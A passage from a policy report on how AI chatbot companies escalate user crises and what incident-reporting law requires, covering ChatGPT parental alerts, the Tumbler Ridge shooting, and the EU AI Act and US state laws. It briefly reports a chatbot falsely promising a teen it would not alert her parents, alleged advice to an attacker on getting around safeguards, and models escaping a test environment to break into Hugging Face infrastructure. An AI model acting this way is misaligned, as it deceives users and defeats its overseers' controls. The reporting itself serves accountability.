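| A "trusted contact" chosen by an adult user | Trained reviewers decide that a conversation about self-harm may indicate a serious safety concern | The user has to choose someone in advance, and that person has to accept |
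| The police | Conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | The criterion doesn't cover users who endanger only themselves |

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the rules for alerting parents, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the rules for alerts about adult users. Neither parents nor contacts see the conversation. Before staff review an adult's case, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person, which gives the user a chance to ask for help directly. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, which may still be too long for someone who is about to act.

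OpenAI's rules are least clear when a teenager is suicidal and their parent doesn't respond. When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was still working out when to contact emergency services in such cases. Its October 2026 instructions tell parents to call emergency services themselves if they believe their child may be in danger.

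Anthropic's emergency criterion is broader because its wording includes harm to the user, but it concerns requests from governments. Anthropic normally gives governments user data only in response to a valid legal demand, such as a warrant. It makes an exception if it believes that there is an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and that the information may avert it. For reports that Anthropic makes on its own initiative, a privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 requires a "good faith belief" but no court order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026). The policy covers consumer accounts but not business ones.

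### Do the alerts reach parents?

The most detailed public test of these alerts is *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media published in October 2026. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half of them before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers on 18 August.

To find out what triggers an alert, they created more than a dozen new accounts for four invented teenagers, aged 13 to 17, and linked each account to a parent's. One teenager was suicidal, one harmed herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent received an alert.

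In a separate test lasting weeks, testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send ChatGPT prompts about many mental health conditions. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts should lead ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource.

| Accounts | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linked account before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
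| One linked account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Not given | Not given | 0 | No alert arrived |

A parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, so the delay before the first alert matters more than the number of alerts per prompt. Headlines such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) therefore make the second row look worse than it is. The two alerts after the launch met OpenAI's one-hour target, whereas Common Sense Media had found delays of 24 hours or more in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. But the two post-launch alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and no further alert came as the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders.

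OpenAI disputed the results. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have "begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and no alert can go out until the linking is complete. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it didn't say how many.

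Suppose that only six had. If the system alerted parents in half of such cases, and the cases were independent, it would fail six times in a row in only one of 64 tests. The result is still bad for OpenAI, unless almost all the accounts were too new. OpenAI's explanation also reveals a gap in the protection, because a teenager may have a crisis on the evening her parents link the accounts. In this test, no alert arrived later.

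Common Sense Media's explanation for the alerts is less well supported than its main finding. It concluded that alerts depend on weeks of conversation about sensitive topics, because only the heavily used accounts produced any. However, testers received the suicide alert on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had only a few days of history unless they had used it earlier. The new accounts were also free, while the alerts after the launch came from a paid account. OpenAI didn't switch on alerts about eating disorders until 10 September, so earlier conversations about them could not have triggered one.

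The test also covered the milder step of offering a hotline. Among the 201 different prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. Replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 over the same period. Both could be true, because ChatGPT could offer more hotlines overall while missing more of the serious cases. It offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

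One of the invented teenagers, Amara, has an abusive father. The test counts the lack of an alert to him as a failure, although an alert might have put her in more danger. OpenAI's identity checks can stop a stranger from posing as a parent, but they can't show whether the real parent is safe to tell. ChatGPT also told one tester using a 16-year-old's linked account that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who relied on that promise might later feel betrayed. An alert would not correct the false promise, so a fault like this belongs in a governance review.

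### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then took her own life in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had noticed the attacker's account but did not tell the police, which makes this a case of failed escalation, although the victims were other people rather than users harmed by ChatGPT.

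In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but made no referral, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had looked at the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a summary by the law firm Edelson, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before making a referral.

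The attacker used ChatGPT through a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under its new criteria if the company discovered it today. Reviewers now accept that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method or a time. The criteria OpenAI published in April 2026 still include the words "imminent and credible", so the change is in the evidence reviewers need. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

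OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary dated that work to "several months ago" in a letter sent later the same month. The company could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned over violence, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a search in the letter. The search would have been sensible, because without it the new criteria protect people only from users the company flags afterwards.

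Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. They would have had eight months' notice, but would have had to act on conversations in which OpenAI saw no imminent plan.

Later reports concern ChatGPT's own replies. In September 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* alleged that the chatbot had described violence vividly and advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards. The article doesn't describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations from November. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI had to re-examine its chatbot's behavior as well as its rules for calling the police.

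### Should companies have a duty to warn?

After the *Mother Jones* article, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports. One possible change is a duty to warn, which would require a company that learns of a serious danger to tell someone who can act on it.

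The main argument for such a duty is that the provider may be the only one who knows about the danger. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, as Sophie Rottenberg did before her suicide. Some of the danger is also foreseeable. In the Tumbler Ridge case, several OpenAI reviewers reportedly thought the police should know, and a legal duty might have given them a stronger argument to put to their superiors.

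Critics worry about false alarms. Dangerous users are so rare that, even after a careful second check, many referrals could concern people who would never have hurt anyone. A visit from armed police can terrify a person in distress, and some American welfare checks have ended with officers killing the person they came to help.

Two recent referrals by Anthropic show how hard it is to tell whether contacting the police prevented violence or sent officers to someone who was only venting. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The arrest report describes an automated flag followed by human review, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared. In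 South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

Companies make mistakes when they enforce their rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. These bans cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how accurate police referrals are. A mistaken referral is also harder to correct than a mistaken ban, which Anthropic can reverse, because it can lead to an arrest. The same page gives the number of child-safety reports but has no figure for referrals over violence.

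A duty to warn could also discourage people from seeking help. A man with suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them if he expects the company to call the police, and the chatbot then cannot direct him to a helpline or a friend. No published study seems to have measured how many chatbot users would react this way. The effect probably depends on whom the company tells, since a contact the user chose is less frightening than a police officer.

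If a law punished companies for missed dangers but not for needless reports, they would report too much. If it applied only to what staff had read, companies would have a reason to read less.

Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wants companies first to disclose the standards they use to escalate cases and to publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then set uniform ones. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how many reports were justified, so companies would also need to learn from the police what happened after each one. Without that information, legislators can't tell whether a lower threshold would save lives or mostly produce more police visits.

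### How therapists' duty differs

Therapists in California have had a comparable duty since the 1970s. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. Other states have since adopted different versions of the duty, and some allow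 therapists to warn without requiring it.

The ruling supports limits on confidentiality when someone's life is in danger. The case also shows that calling the police may not be enough, since Tarasoff died even though the police knew about Poddar.

But a therapist knows who the patient is and can ask whether he means what he says. A chatbot company's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be writing a novel, and they may not know his real name or where he lives. California also later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's current criteria go further, since they allow the company to refer a user who names no target.

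The comparison with therapists is weaker still for suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she might kill herself. Therapists must still treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, which can mean seeing a patient more often or arranging a hospital stay. A chatbot company can't provide that care itself, so it has to rely on the user or on someone it alerts. It also tends to ban violent users, whereas a therapist who has given a warning may be able to keep treating the patient.

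A duty modelled on *Tarasoff* would therefore suit only cases in which a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the user is likely to attack someone soon. When an adult user is suicidal, it is better for the company to first alert a contact the user chose in advance, and to call emergency services if the user's life is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them.

Even a well-designed duty to warn would cover only the danger from one user. A chatbot or a faulty filter can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people in one night, unlike a therapist who misjudges a patient. A law that required companies to send warnings would therefore also need to require them to record each case and examine what the chatbot had written.

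## What the law requires companies to report

A company that learns its chatbot has probably put a user in hospital may have no legal duty to tell any authority. Whether it has one depends mainly on how the law classifies the system, and much less on how ill the user became.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

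The Act doesn't define serious harm to health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists what counts, adapting the rules on medical devices. The list includes any condition that requires a hospital stay and a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. Tom's 26 days in hospital would qualify, but sleeping badly and seeing less of friends probably would not if the user still goes to work.

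The draft sets a higher threshold for breaches of fundamental rights. A breach counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. A provider would not have to report that its recruitment chatbot rejected a single applicant because of her age.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents only when they involve *high-risk* systems. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, high-risk uses include marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and identifying them remotely by their faces or other physical features. General-purpose and companion chatbots are not listed as a category of their own. Emotion recognition is listed, but the Act limits it to systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a voice or a face, which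 excludes a chatbot that infers from typed text that a user is sad.

Health harm from medical devices also falls outside Article 73, because device law already has its own reporting rules. If a high-risk AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### When the clock starts

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure and for a *widespread infringement*, which is a breach of EU law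 that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Providers could dispute when the outer limit of 15 days starts, because the law counts an event as a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that doubts its chatbot made Tom ill could argue that on 9 June it became aware of a hospital stay and a complaint, but not of a serious incident. The 15 days would then start only when investigators had rerun his conversations, so a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. Since the law allows incomplete reports, it is safer for a provider to assume that the 15 days start with a credible complaint.

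The draft guidance applies the but-for test to the harm "in its concrete form". A garbled parenthesis seems to add that the test is met if the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. Indirect causes also count, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

"Probably" is a hard standard to meet for psychological harm. In the earlier example of 300 relapses among heavy users, there was a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused any given relapse. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, the provider would report none of the 300 cases, although its chatbot had caused 100 of them. Under a lower standard, it would report all 300, including 200 that the chatbot did not cause. The lower standard makes more sense for an early-warning system, which is how the European Commission describes the duty.

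The draft also excludes harm that results from a user's "wrong, unexpected use". Providers might try to apply this exclusion when people confide in a product designed for office work. But the Act covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it would be hard to call such conversations unforeseeable after the publicity they received in 2025.

### Monitoring, logs and corrections

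Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a *post-market monitoring* system, which collects and analyses data on how a product performs throughout its life. The data can come from deployers and other sources, but the provider has to collect it and can't just wait for complaints. Monitoring affects reporting because a provider can report only the problems it finds.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would have covered Tom's whole decline, but his provider deleted records after 30 days, so most of the records from that period were lost. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to risk, monitoring and operation, but it doesn't explicitly require a chatbot's log to contain the full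 text of each conversation. A provider might record the time of each session and every filter alert, yet delete the replies that a reviewer most needs to read.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. A deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed.

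Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a governance review.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates, overwritten training data and changed log files as possible alterations. An engineer who wants to change a harmful system prompt quickly should therefore first save the old prompt and have a colleague send a short initial report.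 The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU delayed much of this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

| AI Act provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Record events and keep the logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
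| Article 20 | Correct or withdraw a faulty system | The same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers' monitoring, logs and notices | The same dates |
| Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| Article 55 | Reports on the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The regulation postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Provisions that the regulation did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The start date of Article 73 itself is therefore unchanged.

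Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Article 6, which is in the postponed part, so no systems fall into that category so far. The amended Article 111 leaves little room to argue that the definition has meaning before the duties attached to it begin. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if the design changes significantly after that date. A recruitment tool on sale today would therefore stay outside Article 73 until December 2027, and for longer if its provider didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation doesn't address the status of Article 73 directly, so a court could still take a different view.

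The supporting documents are also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form that September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft is unfinished, with empty brackets in place of some examples. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The regulation gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans.

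When Article 73 takes effect, companies will normally report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Under the new rules, if the same company or group developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the report will generally go to the *AI Office*, a part of the European Commission. The same applies to high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This should make patterns across countries easier to notice, because one office will receive reports that would otherwise be divided among 27 countries.

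Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system wasn't built to make such material but can foreseeably and repeatedly do so, the ban requires its provider to have adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse". A company that ignored victims' complaints, as X reportedly did in the Grok case, would now risk breaking the law. But for images of adults, the ban covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok made would still be legal under it.

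### Advanced general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to Tom's provider even though a chatbot isn't high-risk. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest chatbots run on such models. Providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

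Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, and the Act defines such incidents only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice provides both deadlines and a definition for models, for companies that sign the Code. The commitment explicitly covers harm to a person's mental health.

| Outcome | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Commitment 9 (advanced models) |
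|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to mental health | 15 days, according to the draft guidance | 15 days |

Under Commitment 9, the reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the case is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. The company keeps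 its records for at least five years.

Under Commitment 9, companies should also look for incidents outside their own data, for instance in news reports, research and incident databases, and make it easy for users and deployers to report them. One report can cover several similar incidents that happen close together. The final report should mention related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses. These rules suit standing conditions better than Article 73 does, but a company still doesn't have to report anything until at least one serious incident has occurred.

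The number of reports could be large. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users in the EU. At the rate OpenAI published in 2025, 70,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the chatbot had probably contributed to the hospitalization of one in a thousand of those users, the company would have to file 70 reports for that week. It would hear of only a few of these cases, because hospitals have no duty to tell it.

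Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, still have to comply with Article 55, but they have no fixed deadlines. The duty falls on the provider of the model. If a small companion app runs on another company's model, the app's staff may receive a complaint that the provider never hears about.

The European Commission has published a separate form for these reports. The form makes clear that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should remove one reason companies have for not reporting harm, though plaintiffs' lawyers might still want to see the report for use in a lawsuit.

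The best-known incident disclosed to the AI Office so far involved hacking rather than harm to a user. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI informed the AI Office and the incident was reportable, but future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

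### Frontier-model laws in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
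- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A single death can be enough to require a report under the rules on weights and loss of control. But when a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, nobody has tampered with its weights, and the developer can still change it or switch it off. Calling this "loss of control" would stretch the phrase, because the chatbot is still talking to customers as it was built to do, even if it does so badly.

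Separate suicides can't be added together to meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The provision on deceiving the developer requires no injury, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters a user, because the chatbot isn't hiding anything from the company that made it.

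SB 53 also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This doesn't create a general duty to warn about suicidal or violent users, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. New York amended the act in 2026 to bring its definitions close to California's, so developers will usually not have to report one user's death, for the same reasons as in California.

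Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main innovation is to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could in principle check whether a developer had classified its incidents honestly. Neither California nor New York requires such a check. But an audit would not make a user's illness reportable if it doesn't fit the law's categories.

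### Companion-chatbot laws

A different group of state laws addresses harm to individual users. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company advertises it, so it may well cover a general-purpose chatbot with a memory.

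The *operator*, the company that offers the chatbot to users in California, must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol's details on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

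From 1 July 2027, operators must send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must state how many crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and leave users' personal information out of the reports. The office will publish the data.

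A referral count doesn't measure harm. If an operator improves its filter so that it recognises twice as many suicidal users, referrals double, even though nobody is in more danger and some users are probably safer. An operator with a poor filter would report a reassuringly low number. The count also leaves out delusions, dependence and eating disorders unless the user mentions suicide or self-harm. Operators needn't report what happened after a referral, or whether the chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm beforehand. To compare companies, the office would need at least each company's number of users and its filter's error rates.

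SB 243 lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. "Designed to" is narrower than California's "capable of", so the provider of a general-purpose assistant could argue that it never meant to simulate a relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during it, that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law doesn't require operators to send anyone a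 regular report.

Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require crisis protocols. Both take effect in January 2027.

### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Two American regulators routinely receive reports of individual injuries. Manufacturers of medical devices must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to hurt someone if they happened again, so the requirement covers some near misses.

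Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report an event after becoming aware of it. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Either a single event or a trend in the data can trigger the shorter deadline. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Manufacturers file electronically, and hospitals can use a standard form called 3500A. The FDA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

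"May have contributed" is a much lower standard than "probably caused". If someone like Tom had also lost his job, the manufacturer could not dismiss the case for that reason, since the device might still have been a factor. Hospitals' reporting duties bring in cases that the manufacturer would never have heard of. But the FDA defines a serious injury in largely physical terms: it must threaten life, permanently impair the body, or need medical treatment to prevent such impairment. A hospital stay is not enough by itself, so on this point the EU's draft guidance would cover more psychological harm.

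These rules mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, and a company that doesn't offer its chatbot for diagnosing or treating illness isn't selling a medical device, even if millions of people use it as a therapist.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes whether or not their automated driving software caused them. Under its standing order, as amended in June 2025, companies must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days if someone died or went to hospital, if the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag opened. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into monthly reports. A news story or a customer's complaint about a crash is enough to start the reporting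 period.

This approach works because a crash has a time and a place, and because few cars crash by coincidence within any given 30 seconds. Neither is true of a suicide after months of conversation. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million American users at average risk, about 14,000 of them, or 38 a day, would die by suicide each year regardless of what it writes. If companies had to report every suicide by a recent user, the few informative cases would be hard to find among the rest.

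The FDA's standard, combined with some evidence from the conversation, would suit chatbots better. A provider might have to report any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric hospital stay that it learns of if the chatbot had discussed the danger with the user or supported the beliefs involved. The provider could check this in the transcript within days, without first deciding what would have happened to the user otherwise.

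### Tom's case under each law

Suppose Tom's sister had complained to the provider on 1 December 2026, and that the chatbot runs on one of the provider's own models, which is advanced enough to fall under Article 55. The provider has signed the EU's code. Tom lives in an EU country for the European rows, and in the relevant part of the United States for the others.

| Law | Must anyone report Tom's case? | Who reports, and to whom | By when |
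|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk | – | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Commitment 9 | Yes, if a causal role for the model is reasonably likely | The provider, to the AI Office | 16 December, if the complaint starts the clock |
| California, SB 53 | No, because it fits none of the four categories | – | – |
| New York, RAISE Act | No; the act is not yet in force, and the case would not fit its categories | – | – |
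| Illinois, SB 315 | No; the law is not yet in force | – | – |
| California, SB 243 | Not as a case, but any crisis referral he received in 2026 adds to the annual total | The operator, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | First reports due from 1 July 2027 |
| New York, AI companion law | No, because it requires a protocol but no reports | – | – |
| FDA device rules | No, because the chatbot is not sold as a medical device | – | – |
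| NHTSA order | No, but yes if a self-driving car had put him in hospital | The vehicle company, to NHTSA | 6 December, for the car |

Even the one "yes" for the chatbot is uncertain. Tom's case was only "possible" under the WHO's categories, so the provider could decide that its model was not reasonably likely to have helped cause the harm, and the AI Office would never learn of that decision. If investigators found that the chatbot had told Tom to stop taking his medicine, the provider could hardly avoid reporting.

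If Tom had died, the provider would have had to report to the AI Office by 11 December, even if it only reasonably suspected that the model had contributed. California's SB 53 would still not have required a report.

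## Reviews forced by regulators and courts

If Tom's provider decided that his relapse was a coincidence, a regulator or court could still force the company to reconsider. A regulator could demand the company's records, and a court could order it to change the chatbot. Neither would have to rely on the reporting duties, which mostly don't cover cases like his.

### What outsiders can demand and order

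In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and each state's attorney general enforces similar state laws. Injured people can also sue. In the EU, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models.

| Instrument | What starts it | Records it can reach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study order | The FTC's wish to understand an industry, even without suspicion | Written answers and documents | A public report |
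| FTC civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena | A possible breach of consumer law | Documents, written answers and testimony | A lawsuit, or a settlement with binding conditions |
| State attorney general's subpoena | A possible breach of state consumer law | Much the same | A lawsuit or settlement |
| State consumer-protection suit | Evidence of misleading claims or unfair practices | Internal records relevant to the claims | Court orders to change practices; financial penalties |
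| Private lawsuit | A legally adequate claim by an injured user or bereaved family | Internal records relevant to the claims | Compensation; sometimes orders to change the product |
| European Commission request under the AI Act | A need to check whether a provider complies | Documents, and later access to the model for testing | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

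Plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal records through *discovery*, the stage before a trial when each side has to hand over relevant evidence. A plaintiff needs little proof to reach that stage. David Rosenthal, whose real case resembles Tom's invented one, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). He then went into hospital with mental health problems. If Tom sued, his lawyers could ask for the two flagged conversations, the memory note and the findings on the 140 other users. American law also requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

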